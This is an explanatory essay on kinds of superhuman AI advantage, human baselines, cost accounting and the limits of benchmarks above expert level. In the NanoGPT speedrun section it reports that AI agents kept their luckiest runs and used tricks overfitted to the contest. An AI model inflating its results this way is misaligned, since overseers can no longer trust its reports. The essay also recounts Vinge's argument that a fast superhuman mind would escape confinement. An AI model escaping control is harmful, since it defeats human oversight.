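# Two ways AI can be superhuman: faster, cheaper and broader work, or better work than any human's

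## What "superhuman" can mean

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) call a system superhuman when it outdoes people at some task. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), compares the ways of doing this to competition between bakers. One baker can beat another by getting a cake onto the shelf sooner, by making more cakes in a day, or by making a better cake. Speed and number won't matter to a customer who cares only about taste. Similarly, a program that drafts a competent contract in ten seconds is faster than any lawyer, but its contract may still be worse than the one a good lawyer would write in a week.

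People who call an AI system superhuman usually mean that it has at least one of four advantages. A system has a *speed advantage* when it produces work as good as experts' in less time, and a *cost advantage* when it produces such work for less money. It has a *breadth advantage* when it works at expert quality in more fields than one person can master. It has a *higher ceiling* when its best work is better than anything a person or a team could produce. A system can have any of the first three advantages without improving on the best work already available.

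*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions that AI ported Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Software engineers do ports like this too, so the striking part is the speed. The report also shows how AI can gain a cost advantage without any change in the work. It conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

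None of the four names refers specifically to making more cakes. Volume mostly follows from cost, since anyone who can run one copy of a program cheaply can run many. Speed and cost are less closely related. A company can rent thousands of machines for an afternoon and get a fast answer that costs more than a human expert would have charged.

The *human ceiling* is the best work that any person or team could produce with a stated amount of time and stated tools. Genewein and colleagues use a similar standard, the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its most able member or through a team of the ideal size. The definition specifies time and tools because people can do more with better tools. Without those limits, people could match any AI at anything by first building an equally good AI and then giving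 it the problem. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They reserve the name artificial superintelligence (ASI) for a system that reliably outperforms such groups on virtually all tasks. They add that ASI would also finish perhaps ten times sooner, so their definition combines a speed advantage with work above the human ceiling.

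Nobody can observe the human ceiling directly, so researchers have to estimate it from the best that people have produced so far. People have not produced everything they could, so "no human has done it" is a weaker claim than "no human could do it". Perhaps few people tried, or the ones who tried had other work, or nobody would pay for the attempt. The discovery of DNA's structure is a good example. Watson and Crick were racing people all over the world when they found it in 1953, and a reader commenting on genius under *Superintelligence 5* thought anybody with the right tools would have found it within a few months. An AI that found the structure in 1952 would have done something no human had done, but it would still have been well below the human ceiling.

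The more effort people have already put into a problem, the more an AI's result supports the stronger claim, that no unaided human could do it, rather than just the weaker one. In chess, thousands of gifted players have trained since childhood, with prizes and fame at stake, and the best of them lose to the best programs, so the stronger claim is about as safe as such a claim can be. The same claim is close to a guess for an open problem that three specialists looked at over one summer.

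### Where the distinction comes from

Later writers often quote the definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Irving John Good, a British mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must therefore surpass people in every intellectual activity. The definition compares it with the cleverest individual and doesn't mention teams. It also doesn't specify whether the machine must surpass people by being faster or by being better.

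Good's argument suggests that he wanted more than speed from an ultraintelligent machine. He expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but he still thought such a machine would probably need huge numbers of parts working in parallel, as the brain does. In chess, he thought the machine had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and the human in imagination. He then qualified this by saying that much of what looks like imagination to an amateur is routine to a master, so a machine might seem imaginative to onlookers and even to its programmer.

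Good also considered cost. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but replied that double the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. His argument reads oddly now because it leaves out the possibility that ordinary competence might become very cheap, and matter a great deal for that reason.

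Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, separated the two ideas that Good had run together. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. Imagine yourself shut in your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time you would very likely find a way out. He called this fast-thinking kind of mind "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be something more than a human-equivalent mind with the clock turned up, and he admitted that it was hard to say what. His illustration was a dog's mind running at very high speed: he doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. (The prisoner in the house gets out, so "weak" was never meant as reassurance.)

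Five years later, Bostrom (1998) drew the same contrast under slightly different names in *FAQ*, an entry he posted online. He described weak superintelligence as a human-like brain that runs faster. An uploaded mind running a thousand times faster than a biological one could think a thousand times more thoughts in the same period. Strong superintelligence would be faster and also "qualitatively superior", a difference he illustrated with the same example of a dog. But he warned that the distinction might not be at all clear-cut.

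The computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave a reason for that doubt in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). A mind that runs faster than its surroundings has longer to think about each thing it observes, so it should make better decisions. Hutter concluded that there is no simple boundary between speed and intelligence, but he still considered the distinction meaningful. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. In tic-tac-toe, people can learn a perfect strategy, so a machine can play faster than a person who knows it but not better. A machine can do better work than any human only in tasks where people fall short of the best possible result.

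Bostrom's 2014 book replaced the pair with three forms of superintelligence. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's description of a brain emulation that, running at ten thousand times biological speed, would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

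The speed form corresponds to the speed advantage, and the quality form corresponds to the higher ceiling, with a minimum speed attached. The collective form is harder to place because it describes how a system is built more than what the system is better at. *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it looks like a means to being faster or to doing better things. Unlike a single fast mind, a collective needs a task that splits into parts and parts that can communicate, and no single part runs any quicker. One person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Where a task does split well, a crowd of cheap copies gives a cost advantage, which is not part of any of the three definitions, and often a speed advantage too. It gives a higher ceiling only if the crowd's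 joint work beats what the best human organisation could do.

Breadth doesn't fit neatly into any of them either, because it is part of Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence (2021)* uses "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, and counts both a pocket calculator and a protein-folding predictor as savants. The calculator's advantage is mostly speed, since a patient person with a pencil can get the same sums right. A system can also have a breadth advantage without superhuman skill in any single field. Genewein and colleagues say that a system at human-expert level, and no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between ASI and artificial general intelligence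 (AGI). They use AGI to mean a system about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each can do as it stands, but share the same "indirect reach", because any of them could in time build the others. That is why he doesn't make too much of the distinction. If he is right, the differences matter most before one form has produced the rest, though we can't tell from the definitions how long that would take.

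### Advantages in use

In June 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders offered a more practical division. Their Philadelphia Inquirer article *Will AI take your job?* sorts AI's advantages over workers into speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Speed matters in tasks such as sharpening every frame of a video, which people do well but far too slowly. Scale means doing in millions of places at once what a person does in one, as when software picks an advertisement for each visitor to a website. Scope means breadth. Schneier and Sanders thought that chatbots might not beat skilled people at any one kind of writing or coding, but that no single person could match the best chatbots across all kinds. The first half of that claim quickly became outdated, at least in parts of mathematics. Sophistication means taking account of more interacting factors than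 a person can, and their examples are chess programs and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Sophistication comes closest to meaning better work than any human's, but the two are not the same, since a system can weigh billions of factors and still give a worse answer than a specialist. The article's more useful claim is probably that AI can replace a worker without superhuman accuracy, if it is "merely good and fast" or adequate and available in bulk. The four can also conflict. With a fixed amount of computing power, running more copies generally means less sophistication, and wider scope often reduces accuracy. A large enough difference in speed can also change the task itself. High-frequency trading, for example, has different strategies and risks from ordinary share dealing.

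The word "superhuman" also blurs the distinction between how good a performance is and how much it costs. Quality ranges from better than an average person, through better than an average expert, to better than everyone. Cost ranges from almost nothing, through roughly what a person would charge, to more than anyone would pay for routine work. Knowing one tells you little about the other.

The table has one system for each combination of whether it exceeds the human ceiling and whether it costs more than a person. The Navier–Stokes entry, a proof about the equations of fluid flow, is the least certain. Genewein and colleagues list it among results that AI can reach only at steep computing cost, but saying that nobody had found the proof before is a weaker claim than saying that nobody could, and "dearer" here means that the computing costs more than a mathematician's pay for the same time.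 Prices also change much faster than ceilings. Playing chess at the level of the world champion took a purpose-built IBM supercomputer in 1997 and now takes a phone, and the price of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen at least fivefold a year since 2023.

| System | Against the human ceiling | Against a person's price |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program on a phone | Above: the best players lose to it | Cheaper: next to nothing per game |
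| The OpenAI system behind a 2026 proof that forced Navier–Stokes flows can blow up | Above, provisionally: nobody had found a proof | Dearer: a steep computing bill |
| A chatbot writing routine advertising copy | Below: good copywriters do better | Cheaper: a few cents a page |
| OpenAI's o3 model on the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, December 2024 | Below: it missed puzzles that people solve | Dearer: far more per puzzle than a person costs |

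## Choosing the people, the time and the money to compare with

Whether an AI system does better work than any human, or costs less than a person, depends partly on the *human baseline*, meaning the people testers compare it with and those people's time, tools and pay. Changing the baseline can make the same system look superhuman or mediocre. Anyone judging a claim can first name the people, then fix their time and tools, count the full cost, and report the quality of the work separately from its cost.

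### The people

A system can beat the average person but lose to a typical expert, or beat every individual expert but lose to a good team. On ARC-AGI, a test made up of visual puzzles about coloured grids, the verdict depends on which people the system is compared with. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model solved 91.5% of the 400 public puzzles, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. Online workers average about 64% on that set, so o3 was well above the average person. But ARC Prize noted that people find the puzzles o3 missed straightforward. People get careless or give up, which lowers their average, but they don't all fail the same puzzles, so three people checking each other's answers might well have beaten o3.

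Even among skilled people, the choice of whom to compare with affects the result. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR took these working times from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its researchers' peers. Suppose that contractors new to a program take four hours to fix a bug that its maintainer would fix in one. A model that can only just fix the bug would have a four-hour horizon if METR timed the contractors, but a one-hour horizon if it timed the maintainer.

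### The time

In 2024 METR released RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning research tasks, and gave them to human experts and to AI agents (programs in which a model carries out many steps on its own). The best agents scored higher than the experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored higher when each had 32 hours, because they gained more from the extra time. Someone who hears only the two-hour result could wrongly conclude that AI had overtaken human researchers in 2024.

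It is also a mistake to infer how fast an AI thinks from the clock rate of its chips. The clock in a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second. Synapses in the brain typically fire between one and a hundred times a second. Someone who divides the first number by the second would wrongly conclude that AI thinks at least ten million times faster than people.

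Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, argues that a chip's clock speed doesn't show how fast a model thinks, because very little happens in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading from the nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks. Multiplying two large grids of numbers, the basic operation in a language model, takes about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work efficiently. A typical model has around 100 layers, each layer needs at least two of these multiplications, and no multiplication can start until the previous one finishes. So a single token (a word or part of a word) takes 200 multiplications of 100 microseconds each, or 20 milliseconds, and the model produces about 50 tokens a second. Erdil puts that at roughly 20 words a second, compared with perhaps one for a person typing quickly. The chip can also handle many requests during the same 20 milliseconds,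 which increases the total amount of text but doesn't get any one user an answer sooner.

Erdil went further and denied that the models of early 2024 thought faster than people in any meaningful sense, because the brain's estimated computing capacity is about that of one top GPU. Several readers disagreed. An engineer who works on AI chips replied that hardware with a separate circuit for every connection in a model could run about a million times faster than a brain, although GPT-3.5 would then need about 300,000 times as much silicon. Erdil doubted that signals could cross so much silicon quickly enough, and the engineer proposed using thousands of smaller chips with optical links between them. Another reader calculated that 50 tokens a second comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, far more than any programmer writes. Erdil responded that this ignores quality, because a program can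 produce random tokens extremely quickly, and GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5 but was better at hard problems.

A third reader suggested comparing how long people and models take to do tasks that both can do. This seems the most useful answer, because a claim about a speed advantage has to hold quality fixed, and only this comparison does.

The figure of 50 tokens a second is an estimate for ordinary GPUs in January 2024, and it isn't a limit. In 2025 the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed to specialised chips from companies such as Groq and Cerebras that generate text with much less delay, and argued that a human-level AI need not think at human speed. But how soon a model finishes a job also depends on how much it writes, and many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A model that writes twenty times faster than a person will still finish later if it has to write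 thirty times as many words. In ARC Prize's test, o3 wrote about 56,000 tokens in each attempt at a puzzle.

A system can even be superhuman and slow. Erdil's example is chess in 1997, when a program on an ordinary computer could match the best players only if it had vastly more time than they did. (One reader doubted that a home computer of the period had enough memory for even that.)

### The tools

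In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering computer, beat Brad Rutter and Ken Jennings, the two most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*. *Jeopardy!* players have to press a buzzer before answering, so a player who knows the answer can still lose the chance to give it to someone who presses first. Watson received each clue as a text file the moment the clue appeared on the stage screen, so it didn't have to read the screen or listen to the host. At one point it buzzed first and answered correctly seven times in a row, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*, which also describes the text files.

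Information Today quotes Jennings as saying that the "fastest thumb" wins more games between people than the fastest brain does, and that an electronic thumb makes this worse. IBM did make Watson press a physical button, and Watson waited for the signal that opened the buzzers, whereas Jennings tried to anticipate it. But a machine presses with almost the same delay every time. The match couldn't separate what Watson knew from how reliably it pressed a button. Asking all three players to write down an answer to every clue would have done so. (Chatbots have since made general-knowledge questions routine for computers, so there's not much demand for a rematch.)

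The argument over AlphaStar was more complicated, because its developer had tried to match the human players' speed. AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and direct armies in real time. In December 2018 it beat a professional known as TLO by five games to none. TLO was playing Protoss, one of the game's three races, which was not his speciality. After another week of training, AlphaStar beat a stronger Protoss player, MaNa, by the same score.

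DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (January 2019), compared average actions per minute, which were 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that its program had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. Five days later it clarified that TLO's rapid-fire keys had inflated his number, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either man's.

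Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, checked the recordings to see when those bursts happened. In the second game, MaNa was busiest near the start, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar was busiest in battle. Professionals playing each other usually peaked at about 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, measured over five seconds, and Korzekwa couldn't confidently identify any who exceeded 450. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. It could therefore have a lower average than MaNa and still be much faster at the moments that decided the game. Korzekwa thought speed was probably why AlphaStar won, but that the question was harder to settle than DeepMind's critics had suggested.

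AlphaStar also had the advantage of seeing the whole map at once, except for enemy units that were out of sight of its own. Human players see only one part of the map at a time and have to move a camera to see the rest. In an exhibition game in January, MaNa beat a new version of AlphaStar that had to use the camera. That game is weak evidence that the camera mattered, because the new version had also received only half as much training, and in DeepMind's internal rankings it was almost as strong as a version that saw the whole map.

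For the version it published in *Nature* that October, DeepMind worked out stricter limits with TLO. AlphaStar had to use the camera and could take at most 22 actions, including camera movements, in any five seconds. The game's own counter may register one of these actions as up to three, so the limit isn't directly comparable with Korzekwa's figures. Under these rules AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, according to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019). TLO said its control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve, and MaNa could still spot weaknesses. This fairer test gives better evidence of how well AlphaStar played, but it supports a smaller claim, because a player ranked above 99.8% of the others isn't necessarily better than the best.

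### The full cost

AI companies usually quote the price of running a model, but a buyer pays for work that is good enough to use. Some attempts fail, and somebody has to find out which. If each attempt succeeds with the same probability, independently of the others, then:

*cost per accepted result = (cost of one attempt + cost of one check) ÷ success rate*

Suppose an attempt costs $2, an expert charges $50 to check it, and half the attempts are good. Getting a good one takes two attempts on average, at $52 each, so an accepted result costs $104. METR describes a simpler measure called cost-of-pass, which divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success and leaves out the check. That would give $4 here, one twenty-sixth of the full cost. Nearly all the money goes on checking, so halving the price of an attempt lowers the total only to $102, while halving the price of a check lowers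 it to $54. GDPval, a test of professional work, has cost estimates that include expert review and rework.

The same formula applies to people. If a freelancer charges $80, does acceptable work 95% of the time and needs the same $50 check, an accepted result costs about $137, and the AI is cheaper. If the client trusts the freelancer enough to skip the check, the cost falls to about $84, and the AI is more expensive. The formula underestimates the cost of an AI that fails in the same way every time, because further attempts add to the bill without producing acceptable work. It also assumes that the checker is right, so it leaves out the later cost of bad work that passes the check.

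A score can leave out a large cost, as o3's result on ARC-AGI shows. On 100 puzzles that OpenAI hadn't seen, o3 scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. Commentators first estimated the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize now estimates $4,560, based on the price of a later OpenAI model. It had paid people about $5 a puzzle for the same work.

o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at a cost of $26 per puzzle. Going from six attempts to 1,024 added about 12 correct answers and about $450,000, or roughly $38,000 for each extra puzzle solved. The scores alone don't show this cost, and ARC Prize responded by requiring entrants to report efficiency, such as computing cost, alongside their scores. It also expected the cost of such performance to fall quickly, and called the result a real breakthrough in handling unfamiliar problems despite the price. That seems fair, given how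 quickly such prices have fallen.

### Quality and budget on one graph

The most informative way to report quality and budget separately is to plot the score against the budget, in hours or dollars, with one line for the AI and one for people. On such a graph, the RE-Bench results at two hours and at 32 hours are points on the same two lines, which cross somewhere in between.

When the lines cross, anyone claiming that the AI is better has to say at what budget, because the AI does better work for the money below the crossing point and people do better work above it. When the AI's line is higher at every budget, METR suggests dividing what people spend to reach a given score by what the AI spends to reach it. A large ratio shows a cost or speed advantage, but not a higher ceiling. For example, if an AI reaches in an hour the score that people reach in a week, and neither improves after that,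 the AI is much faster but its best work is no better. The AI has a higher ceiling only if its line reaches a score that the human line doesn't reach at any budget. If the AI's line goes flat below the best human score, the AI may be very good value at small budgets, but spending more on it won't close the gap.

Until recently the flat line was the usual pattern. The philosopher Toby Ord discusses a METR chart in which people's costs rise in step with the length of the task, while every agent's line eventually levels off. The human line is nearly straight partly because METR measures a task's length by how long people take, but that doesn't explain why the agents' lines level off. Cunningham (2026) wrote in *Expenditure on Agents* in April that agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between. The Navier–Stokes proof,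 which had a steep computing bill, is an exception, and o3's score on ARC-AGI was an earlier one.

An agent that gets more than a person out of the first $1,000 won't necessarily get twice as much if it is run again, because it may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement. METR (2026) compares such an agent to an apple picker who quickly clears the low branches but can't reach the high ones, so sending the same picker back doesn't help much.

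METR tested this in July 2026 on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. To set a human baseline, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the labour behind each record from the code. METR estimated that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a record from March 2026.

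The lines crossed at between $0 and $3,300. Much of the apparent progress disappeared when METR reran the agents' programs, because training times vary by chance and the agents had kept their luckiest runs. In the reruns, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had gained nothing, while GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Some of that gain came from tricks too closely fitted to the contest, and the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's. METR roughly estimates all the human labour in the contest at $250,000, so agents working alone had contributed very little by comparison.

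These crossing points depend heavily on the human baseline. If 1% of improvement really takes only $1,000 of human labour, Opus 4.8's line crosses the human one at $120. If it takes $10,000, the crossing moves to $14,400, although nothing about the model has changed. The two sides of the comparison also include different things. The agents' costs were mostly for experiments on 32 chips, which METR thinks they used inefficiently, while the human line covers labour alone. (The two contestants said they had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing across all their records.)

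The results also date quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had come out since the models in the test. The $3,300 figure is therefore not a reliable guide to the current limit. METR expects that agents' returns will eventually stop falling off faster than people's, leaving no crossing to measure.

METR compared agents working alone with people working alone, but many workplaces combine the two. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how to report such a combination. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly split about 106,000 women into two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an AI system assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

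Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer, so AI caught more cancers without raising more false alarms. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed a cancer that screening had missed (1.55 per thousand, compared with 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) had already reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that the workload was 44% lower with AI, at 61,248 readings compared with 109,692 without it.

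If the researchers had published only the number of cancers found per reading, the AI group would have scored 2.3 times higher. A clinic could reach the same figure while missing more cancers than before, if it cut its readings far enough. Two separate results let a hospital see that quality went up while the work went down. They don't show the full cost, because a count of readings leaves out the price of the software. They also don't show how the AI would do alone, because at least one radiologist still read every scan.

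## What benchmarks can and cannot show above expert level

A benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) can have a fair human baseline and a full account of costs and still be unable to show whether an AI does better work than any human. This can happen if people can reach the maximum score, if the pass mark is work as good as a professional's, if the headline number is an average over many fields, or if the test measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. Most well-known benchmarks have at least one of these features.

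### Scores that stop at a maximum

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for people under 20, has six problems worth seven points each, so the maximum score is 42. In 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35, enough for a gold medal, while five human contestants scored 42. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored 42, as Chen reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). Huawei announced a perfect score the same week, and seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). An investor then gave the problems to four more AI systems and reported that each scored 42.

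All these systems and the seven young people have the same score, so we can't use it to tell which of them is the best mathematician. A system that could settle questions mathematicians have failed to answer for a century would also get 42, the maximum. The organisers choose problems whose solutions they already know and which a gifted teenager can solve in a few hours, and they award no marks for anything beyond that.

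The scores do show how quickly AI got to the top. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind's systems scored 28 in 2024, but experts had to translate the problems into a formal language and the computing took days. A year later, DeepMind's system read the problems in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. The contest can't measure further improvement in the quality of the proofs.

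A test has reached *saturation* when the top scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish the best systems. This can happen within months. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics questions with known answers. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest part, Tier 4, and Claude Fable 5 has since scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model. Even a much better mathematician, human or AI, could score at most two points higher than Astra.

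Whether a model has saturated a benchmark can also depend on the software around it. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test from ARC Prize. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that ARC Prize recorded that score with what it calls a Provider Adapter, but only 62.7% with its own standard software.

A system can answer every question in a benchmark correctly and still score below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. Margondai and colleagues cite work reporting errors in the answers to 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. A system that knew every correct answer could disagree with the key on all of those questions and score only 93.5%, less than a system that had memorised the key.

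A benchmark made of research problems still has a maximum score if people have already solved the problems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a non-profit project, gave five AI systems 24 hours to solve ten research problems that had human proofs of at most 12 pages. A system called ProofCouncil, which calls GPT-6 Astra many times, solved nine for $1,888 in total, while Astra queried directly solved seven for $36. Each problem was solved by at least one system, so a future system has almost no room to do better on correctness. The thirty expert reviewers also graded the quality of the writing and whether the answers credited earlier work, where there is much more room to improve. They found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten answers.

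### Pass marks set at professional quality

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

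A sixteenfold rise is strong evidence that AI can now do much more paid work at a professional standard, but it isn't evidence that AI does such work better than people, because each project counts only as a pass or a fail. A logo as good as the freelancer's earns the same credit as the best logo anybody has ever drawn. If an agent passes 41.3% of projects, the index is the same whether its work on them matches the professionals' or is better than any human could produce. Even a score of 100% would mean only that the agent did at least as well on every project as the person the client happened to hire.

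The pass mark is still demanding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a test of six models, including those two, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

GDPval, a similar test from OpenAI, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write the tasks from their own work. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and ends in a document, a spreadsheet, a set of slides or something else that a client could use. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. (The disguise wasn't perfect, since Grok occasionally referred to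 itself as Grok.)

Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models in the original GDPval test, with 47.6% wins or ties. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes, so we can infer little from that figure about the strongest models of late 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, its announcement of the next version, OpenAI promises professional work that matches industry standards, which is also only a claim to match people.

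When wins and ties are added together, a system scores 100% whether it ties with the professional every time or wins every time, so the score can't distinguish matching the professional from doing better. Reporting wins separately would help, although a system that nearly always beat one experienced professional might still lose to the best in the occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their measure has no upper limit, because they could replace the human work with work from stronger and stronger models. That is true of the method, but the score can't go above 100% while the comparison is still with human work.

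A fixed standard of quality is more useful for measuring speed and cost advantages. In one of GDPval's scenarios, an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, tries again if it isn't good enough, and does the task alone if no draft is. Suppose the task takes seven hours, a review takes one, the model's own time is negligible and 47.6% of drafts are good enough. If the expert tries only once:

*expected time = 1 + (1 − 0.476) × 7 ≈ 4.7 hours*

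The expert therefore works about one and a half times as fast with the model as without it. Margondai and colleagues point out that the often-repeated claim that models do such tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply is based only on running the model and leaves out review and rework.

### Averages over many fields

Imagine an exam with the same number of questions in each of 40 fields. An AI scores 85 in every field. Each human specialist scores 95 in one field and 20 in the other 39, so a specialist's average is:

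*(95 + 39 × 20) ÷ 40 = 21.9*

The AI's average is almost four times as high as any person's, but in every one of the 40 fields it scores ten points below a specialist. A team of 40 specialists, each answering the questions in their own field, would average 95 and beat the AI. The AI's advantage is breadth, which may be very useful to someone whose question falls between several fields or who can't find a specialist. Someone who has a question about heart surgery and can ask a heart surgeon should still do so.

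Phan and colleagues published Humanity's Last Exam in 2025, when leading models were already scoring over 90% on MMLU. It has about 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, from ancient inscriptions to hummingbird anatomy, and hardly anyone knows about both. An AI that answered half of them would almost certainly beat any person who sat the whole exam alone, but it might still know less about each subject than the specialists who wrote the questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 comes first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a version called HLE-Diamond, but that ranking doesn't compare either model with a specialist.

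Averages can hide differences between AI systems in the same way. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for software engineering would have picked the one that scored lower in that field.

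Comparing an AI with specialists one field at a time helps show whether it outperforms them or only covers more fields. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, made this comparison in 2023. Experts who had or were pursuing doctorates scored 65% on questions in their own fields, or 74% excluding mistakes they later recognised. The best model then scored 39%. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.7%, so on this test AI had overtaken specialists in their own fields. GPQA can't show much more than this, because it has an answer key and a maximum score.

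### Difficulty measured in human hours

METR measures a model's time horizon by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and giving the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Margondai and colleagues give the usual summary that horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019.

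A success rate of 50% is too low for most unsupervised work, and the horizon shrinks quickly at higher rates. Toby Ord found that METR's data fit a simple model in which the AI has the same chance of going wrong in each minute of the task:

*success rate = 0.5^(task length ÷ horizon)*

With this formula, a model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. Margondai and colleagues describe a slightly steeper drop, with the task length at 80% success roughly a quarter of the length at 50%.

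Time horizons are measured on tasks that people can do, so a long horizon isn't evidence that a model does better work than a person. When a model succeeds at a 100-hour task, it has done work that a person could do in 100 hours. The horizon by itself also doesn't show that the model is faster, because the 100 hours are the person's time, and the model might have taken ten minutes or two weeks.

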